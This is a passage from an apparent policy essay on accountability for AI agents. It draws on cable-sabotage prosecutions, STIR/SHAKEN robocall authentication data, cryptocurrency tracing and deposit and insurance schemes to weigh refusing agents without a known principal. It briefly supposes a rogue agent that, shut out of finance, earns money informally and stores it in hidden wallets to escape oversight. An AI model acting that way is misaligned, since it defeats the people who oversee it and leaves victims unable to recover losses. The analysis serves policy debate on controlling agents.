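2. Both countries can therefore try it, unless Article 97 rules Finland out.
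3. An anchor that falls unexpectedly is an incident of navigation. Giving the authorities false information and dragging the anchor for three more hours is not.
4. Where two countries have a claim, the convention calls for a fair solution, and Finland suffered most of the harm.

The third step is the most open to challenge. When the International Law Commission drafted an earlier version of the article in 1956, it gave damage to a submarine cable as an example of an incident of navigation. The Court of Appeal thought this made no difference on these facts. Its argument is good, since the drafters presumably weren't thinking of a crew that carried on after a warning. But the court relied on prosecutors' allegations about the crew's conduct, which no trial has yet established.

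The judgment sent the case back to the district court, but the officers had gone home to Georgia and India soon after the dismissal. The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court* describes a prosecution as unlikely because they probably won't return. Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026) reported in late October that an application for leave to appeal to the Supreme Court was under way.

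The three officers were still in Finland when a court there ruled that it couldn't try them, but they had left by the time a higher court ruled that it could. Estlink 2's owners are claiming about €105 million from them, including €55.3 million for repairs and about €50 million for lost income. Even if the owners win, the officers are unlikely to have that much money.

### Two other captains

Finland did better with the Fitburg than with the Eagle S. The Fitburg, a cargo ship, damaged two telecommunications cables in the Gulf of Finland on 31 December 2025. Finland seized the ship the same day and later released it, but used travel bans to keep the captain and the boatswain (the senior deckhand) in the country. On 5 November 2026, the district court that had dismissed the Eagle S case sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months.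 gCaptain reports that they must also pay about €1.9 million in damages.

A Finnish court found that the captain and boatswain of the Fitburg acted intentionally when the ship dragged its anchor chain and part of the anchor along the seabed for about 130 kilometres. Perälä (2026), in *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*, reports that the court took jurisdiction because the crimes were intentional and had their consequences in Finland. Both men deny wrongdoing and dispute Finland's jurisdiction, and the captain is appealing.

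The verdict doesn't show that Russia ordered the damage. Before the verdict, Martin reported that officials from several countries around the Baltic and North seas were increasingly confident that the cable breaks were accidents.

In the third case, the flag state did prosecute. The Newnew Polar Bear, whose anchor tore open the Balticconnector pipeline in 2023, was registered in Hong Kong, and its captain, Wan Wenguo, was in custody there. But on 18 November 2026, a month before the trial was due, prosecutors dropped the charge of criminal damage. *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages* (Mok, 2026) cites press reports that prosecutors couldn't locate key witnesses. Wan admitted two minor navigation offences, was fined about $500 and was deported to mainland China.

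Mok takes this as proof that the countries harmed should handle such cases themselves. They probably should where they can, but the evidence from Hong Kong is ambiguous. Prosecutors there had the defendant but may have lacked witnesses, who were thousands of kilometres away, or may not have tried very hard to find them. China did not cooperate with Finland's investigation, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

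Investigators knew which ship had done the damage in all three cases, but in two of them no one was convicted for it. Similarly, E might have the name of the man in country A, his prompts and the record of every order, and still be unable to put him on trial. Even a cooperative country can take a long time to hand over a suspect. Although Britain is one of America's closest partners, Navinder Sarao, the London spoofer, appeared in an American court 18 months after his arrest.

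E has more power over the money, because the exchange and the broker are on its territory. If E acts before he withdraws his profits, it can freeze the shell company's account without A's help. Investigators therefore have a good reason to spend the first days on the account, even if the agent's prompts would reveal more.

### Recognising foreign credentials

Agent credentials could remove some of this delay by giving the broker in E a name before the first trade. But the man would probably get his agent's credential in B, where his company is. Although the broker can check the signature almost instantly, it can't tell from the signature whether the issuer in B checked who was behind the nominee director or would answer a question from E's police.

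The EU has solved a simpler version of this problem for people. A member state can submit its national electronic identity scheme to the others for review, graded low, substantial or high for how carefully it checks identities. Public services elsewhere in the EU that need a secure login must then accept schemes with a high enough grade, and a state can be liable for damage if its scheme fails. This works among countries that share a court and a data protection law, and would be harder to extend beyond them.

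For agents, countries would first have to agree on what a mandate means. A permission to "trade up to $10,000" could apply to one order, one day or the agent's whole period of operation. Countries would also need grades for how issuers check principals, including whether issuers look for the beneficial owner. Finally, an issuer in B would need a way to tell brokers in E within minutes that it has cancelled a credential.

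Disclosure would be the hardest thing to agree on. If the credential shows only a pseudonym, the issuer would have to give investigators in E the name behind it within a fixed time, say the 10 days of the EU's production orders. Without that promise, E's investigators would again have to send requests for legal assistance, this time to the credential's issuer. B would have to change any secrecy law that prevents disclosure, and it would reasonably want to keep a right to refuse political requests.

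Promises of this kind are easy to make, as the travel rule shows. Recognition should therefore depend on how issuers behave. Countries could send issuers test requests and publish the share answered on time.

Since 1982, European port authorities have inspected foreign ships under a joint scheme, whichever flag they fly. They rank flags by how often inspectors detain their ships. Ships with badly ranked flags get more inspections, and the worst can be refused entry. The scheme doesn't need every flag state to cooperate, because the ships have to come into port. A group of countries with large exchanges could treat credential issuers the same way, provided they could agree on the ranking and keep diplomatic quarrels out of it.

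## Should agents without a known principal be refused service?

European ports can refuse entry to ships under the worst-ranked flags. Banks, exchanges and websites could likewise turn away any AI agent that doesn't show who its principal is. The argument for requiring them to do so has four premises:

1. When an agent does harm, somebody should have to answer for it.
2. Principals behave better when others can identify them, or at least their victims can recover something.
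3. A rule would reach the agents that do the harm as well as the honest ones.
4. The costs to privacy and access are acceptable.

The third is the most doubtful, and American telephone companies have been testing something close to it since 2021.

### Paying victims without finding anyone

Few people would dispute the first premise after a blackout, but it is less obvious for ordinary losses, where the victim mostly wants the money back. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, and the customer gets the refund even if nobody finds the fraudster. A similar scheme could cover fraud by agents.

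But the fraudster keeps what he took and can try again the next day, with little effort if an agent does the work. So a weaker version of the premise still holds. Somebody has to be able to stop the agent and somebody has to pay, but neither has to be the principal.

### Fines that nobody pays

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received *robocalls*, automated calls that play a recorded or computer-generated message. An AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Investigators soon identified the person responsible as Steve Kramer, a political consultant, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined him $6 million.

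The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) states that neither the agency nor the Attorney General collected any fines under the main robocall law in 2024. It lists ten cases, including Kramer's, in which the FCC referred unpaid fines to the Justice Department, the oldest in 2018. In the shell-company experiments, too, a warning about penalties barely changed what firms did.

Identification can still have consequences other than fines. The Industry Traceback Group (2025), a telephone-industry body that traces suspected illegal calls, reports that the caller was warned or cut off in 69% of the traces it completed in 2024, down from 84% in 2023. However, a caller cut off by one phone company can look for another.

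The second premise therefore holds best for principals with assets or a reputation to lose. For other principals, it depends on whether an intermediary acts on the name. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that put the fake Biden calls on the network, did pay $1 million to settle with the FCC.

### How caller authentication works

Callers can *spoof* a number, making the recipient's phone display a number that isn't theirs. To discourage this, large American phone companies have had to sign calls since June 2021 under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade, or *attestation*. The recipient's company then checks the signature. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, describes three grades:

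| Attestation | Does the signing company know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's link to the number? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (full) | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | No, for example because the call came from abroad | No |

The signature on a phone call identifies the phone company, while the caller's identity stays in that company's files. Signed web traffic from agents similarly identifies the software supplier rather than the user.

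Tracing an unsigned call is laborious because each phone company in the chain knows only which company handed it the call. The Industry Traceback Group asks the recipient's company where the call came from, then asks the company it names the same question, and continues until it reaches the first company in the chain. The average trace in 2024 took 4.9 steps. A proper signature identifies the first company immediately.

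### Signed robocalls

In the latest figures, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, TransNexus found that 54.8% of calls still had a signature when they arrived, the highest share it has recorded. TransNexus sells call-authentication software and collects data from hundreds of phone companies that use it.

| Calls | Share of all calls | Robocalls among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A-level signature | 33.8% | 1.6% |
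| B-level signature | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C-level signature | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| All calls | 100% | 3.2% |

TransNexus gives no rate for unsigned calls, but a rough estimate is possible if the 3.2% covers signed and unsigned calls alike. Out of every 100 calls, the number of robocalls with a graded signature is

33.8 × 1.6% + 5.7 × 3.8% + 8.0 × 7.8% ≈ 1.4.

That leaves about 1.8 robocalls among the other 52.5 calls, or 3.5%. (Some 7.3 of those 52.5 calls had a signature too, but TransNexus doesn't give their grade.)

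A call with an A-level signature is therefore about half as likely as the average call to be a robocall. But more than 40% of robocalls are signed, and unsigned calls are apparently less suspect than those with a C-level signature.

Samples of illegal calls look worse. The FCC cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had an A or a B. Lingo gave an A to 3,978 of the fake Biden calls after taking its customer's word that the customer was entitled to use the numbers.

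Some wrong grades are honest mistakes, because a company that sells through resellers may not know who the final customer is. But phone companies also earn money from the calls they carry, and some apparently accept anyone who pays. Smaller carriers seem to give more wrong grades. The FCC quotes data from the first half of 2025 in which some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers gave an A to 57%. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* also lists weak signing by smaller carriers as one reason trust in the A grade is falling.

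The companies responsible are not hard to find. One telecom firm told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. The system has identified many of the intermediaries responsible, but other companies keep accepting their traffic.

### Did the calls stop or move?

Estimates of the number of robocalls conflict. USTelecom's *Illegal Robocalls Issue Brief* (2025) says scam robocalls are down more than 80% from their peak. USTelecom, a trade association, leads the Industry Traceback Group, so it has an interest in the system looking successful. CBS News' *Americans are getting 2.5 billion robocalls a month* describes a consumer group's finding that the monthly average rose from 2.14 billion in 2024 to 2.56 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Both could be right, because the consumer group also counted telemarketing. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received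 Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) gives a higher figure, but it covers all automated calls, including wanted ones such as appointment reminders.

Complaints to the FCC are better evidence. Between 2021 and 2024, complaints about false caller ID fell by 49%, from 57,075 to 29,180, while complaints about sales calls to people on the national Do Not Call list fell by only 25%. In 2024, complaints about sales calls rose again while those about false caller ID kept falling. Spoofing probably did decline, since people getting tired of complaining wouldn't explain why the two categories moved in different directions. Some callers seem to have switched to numbers they had obtained properly.

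TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* contains other signs of movement. About half of all traces ended abroad in 2020, but fewer than 10% did in 2025. The phone companies reported their own locations, however, so the drop may not be real. Traces also turned up 30 or more new phone companies a month. Most said they were American, and some had registered under the stolen identities of real businesses.

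Other callers avoid the signature altogether. Older parts of the telephone network can't carry it, and TransNexus suspects in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* that some companies route calls through them to hide their own role. Fraudsters also use SIM boxes, devices holding many mobile SIM cards, to make their calls seem to come from ordinary phones. The Industry Traceback Group traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes in 2024. In about 7% of completed traces that year, the phone company said someone had hacked its customer's system or account.

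Expelling the worst companies has been slow. In December 2024 the FCC ordered more than 2,000 phone companies removed from a register they must be on to sign calls. STI-GA (2026), which governs the signing system, could match only 52 of them to companies with permission to sign, and by the end of 2025 only seven faced losing that permission as a result. Some had quickly registered again, and others may have had a second registration under an affiliate's name. By contrast, 99 companies lost their permission that year for not paying their fees.

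Overall, the unidentified traffic seems to have shrunk a little, and much of it seems to have moved elsewhere. Supporters of compulsory identification can fairly reply that the telephone system never tested refusal, because unsigned calls still go through. That may change, as the FCC has proposed banning phone companies from accepting unsigned calls on internet-based networks. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC also voted on 19 November to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers.

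At present, though, refusal would block a lot of legitimate activity. According to TransNexus' August figures, blocking every unsigned phone call would stop at most 1.8 robocalls and at least 43 other calls out of every 100 calls. A rule for AI agents would have the same problem if it took effect before most honest agents had credentials.

### Wallets that need no name

An agent that a bank refuses can still use cryptocurrency. A crypto wallet needs only a secret key and an address computed from it, so a program can create one instantly. Hadfield and colleagues warn that a rogue agent shut out of ordinary finance could earn money in the informal economy and store it in hidden wallets. They suggest that AI companies train their models to refuse to deal in cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to. This training might restrain a hosted model that strays from its task, but it wouldn't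 stop a criminal who gives the model that instruction or retrains an open-weight model.

Investigators can still trace payments from a wallet that has no name attached. On Bitcoin and most other blockchains, anyone can see every transfer between addresses, and the record is permanent. Analysts start from a known address, such as one that received a ransom, and follow the money forward. They also group addresses that probably have the same owner, such as those that fund a single bitcoin payment, because whoever makes the payment normally needs the secret key to each one. When the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities, investigators can ask it for the account holder's name.

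Investigators sometimes don't need a known principal to recover money. In May 2021 the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid hackers 75 bitcoin. The FBI followed the payment through the public ledger, obtained the key to the address where 63.7 of the bitcoin had ended up, and seized them a month after the payment.

The response to the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 was less successful. The FBI blamed North Korea within a week, and anyone could see the thieves' early transfers. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that 69% of the money was still traceable, 28% had "gone dark" and only 4% was frozen. Thieves can pass coins through *mixers*, which pool many people's money and pay it out to new addresses, or exchange the coins for currencies such as Monero that hide the details of each payment.

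Agents may also have less need to cash out than human thieves. A thief who wants a house eventually has to turn his coins into dollars, usually through a business that asks for his passport. An agent can spend its coins directly on servers and other agents' work, so its money might never reach such a business.

Stablecoins are easier to control because the companies that issue the main ones can freeze the tokens at any address. They need a reason to do so, but they don't need to know who owns the address. If agents mostly pay each other in stablecoins, as they do through x402, the authorities would keep some power over the agents' money even if banks refused to serve them. They would have less power over agents that hold bitcoin or Monero.

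### What anonymous users stand to lose

The fourth premise looks different to someone who relies on an agent. Flanagan lists people who use one because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, to look for affordable housing, or to find out whether they can afford to retire. Such a person may be hiding nothing illegal and still not want every website to know who is asking.

A service can often confirm an agent's authority without knowing its principal's name. Flanagan also points to a commercial motive for identifying agents, since an agent that compares prices and buys without seeing advertisements threatens some companies' business. A shop allowed to refuse unidentified agents for safety could use the same power to refuse agents that only hurt its sales.

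A refusal rule can also hurt people who aren't its target. Some deaf people make calls through an interpreter on a video link. Convo, which provides this service, worries that its calls will get a C rating and that phone companies will block them as spam. Hadfield and colleagues note that people who use the web without agents may have to prove that they aren't agents themselves.

A separate objection, which Reyzelman (2026) makes in *Intent, Not Identity*, is that a service can know who is behind an agent without knowing whether to admit it, because a name reveals nothing about what the agent will do. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, an agent with a valid OpenAI signature would probably have looked safe, because OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer. Asking the agent about its intentions is no better, because its principal can lie.

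A record of past behaviour is some guide to intent, and a service can keep such a record only if it recognises returning visitors. It can recognise them by a stable pseudonym as well as by a real name. A real name matters more after something has gone wrong. Both objections therefore favour the pseudonymous registries, which keep the name sealed until there is a legal reason to release it.

Hadfield and colleagues would also vary the requirement with the risk, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Agents would face stricter checks before opening bank accounts, renting AI chips or making biological materials. This answers much of the privacy objection, but somebody still holds a list of names, which a thief could steal or a government could demand for its own purposes.

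### Doing without the principal's name

One option is to **make the last identified intermediary liable**. This drops the second premise, because the pressure falls on a business that has already been found, and it no longer matters whether the principal can be identified or would care. The Industry Traceback Group does a mild version of this. When a trace ends at a company that turns out to be an impostor or won't cooperate, the group places responsibility on the company that pointed to it. The FCC's proposals go further and would require each phone company to check who owns the companies that send it calls, monitor their traffic and take effective steps to prevent any illegal calls. The present rule requires such steps only against a "high volume" of illegal calls.

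The FCC starts with phone companies because there are few of them. Its register lists 10,872, while Americans have 471 million telephone connections. Checking companies is cheaper than checking customers and intrudes on fewer people. For agents, the equivalent might be a cloud host or a payment company, with duties like the ones brokers already have for their customers' orders.

Choosing how strict to make the liability is hard. If intermediaries have to pay only when they were careless, some will take the fees and hope nothing goes wrong, as Lek did with Avalon. Making them pay even when they were careful would probably lead them to refuse any customer they can't check, which would bring back compulsory identification as company policy.

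**Require a deposit or insurance.** This drops the first premise, since a victim can be paid even if no person ever answers for the harm. An agent could put down money under a pseudonym and lose it for misconduct. The deposit has to be large if cheats are hard to catch. Suppose an agent's principal can make $1,000 by cheating, has a 20% chance of being caught, and would then lose both the gain and the deposit. Cheating earns him an average of

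80% × $1,000 = $800,

so the deposit has to be more than

$800 ÷ 20% = $4,000

to make it unprofitable. If the chance of being caught is only 5%, the figure rises to $19,000. Few people could leave that much with every shop their agents visit, and many of those whom anonymity protects could not afford it at all.

Insurance spreads the cost, though the insurer will usually want to know whom it is insuring. Oil tankers offer a precedent. An international convention requires most tankers to carry insurance against oil spills, and victims can claim directly from the insurer even if the owner is hidden. Some shadow-fleet tankers got around this with certificates from a bogus Norwegian insurer, so somebody would have to check agents' insurance too.

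**A service can limit the action itself.** A shop can require payment before delivery, and a bank can delay large transfers. This mostly does away with the first two premises, because nobody has to answer for harm that doesn't happen. But a principal can easily get around limits on each agent by using several agents. As with sub-agents, somebody has to add up what all of one principal's agents spend, though a shared pseudonym would be enough for that.

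A limit on the thing being protected avoids that problem. If the water company's pumps physically can't exceed a safe pressure, it doesn't matter whether the command comes from the contractor, a thief or a thousand agents. Such a limit also doesn't need the third premise, because it doesn't depend on a rule reaching the right agents. It is the only one of these substitutes that works against an intruder, who won't post a deposit and may be using an account stolen from the intermediary's customer. But designers have to anticipate the harm, and many useful systems can't be made safe this way. For example, limiting what anyone can do with a hospital's records would also limit what its doctors can do with them.

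Refusing agents without a known principal makes the most sense when they want something that could do great harm and that they can't easily get elsewhere, such as direct access to a stock exchange or a large number of AI chips. A shop that sells kitchen blenders has much less reason to insist on knowing the principal if it has already been paid. If it refuses unidentified agents, many will come back through an ordinary browser, and the shop will no longer know that they are agents.
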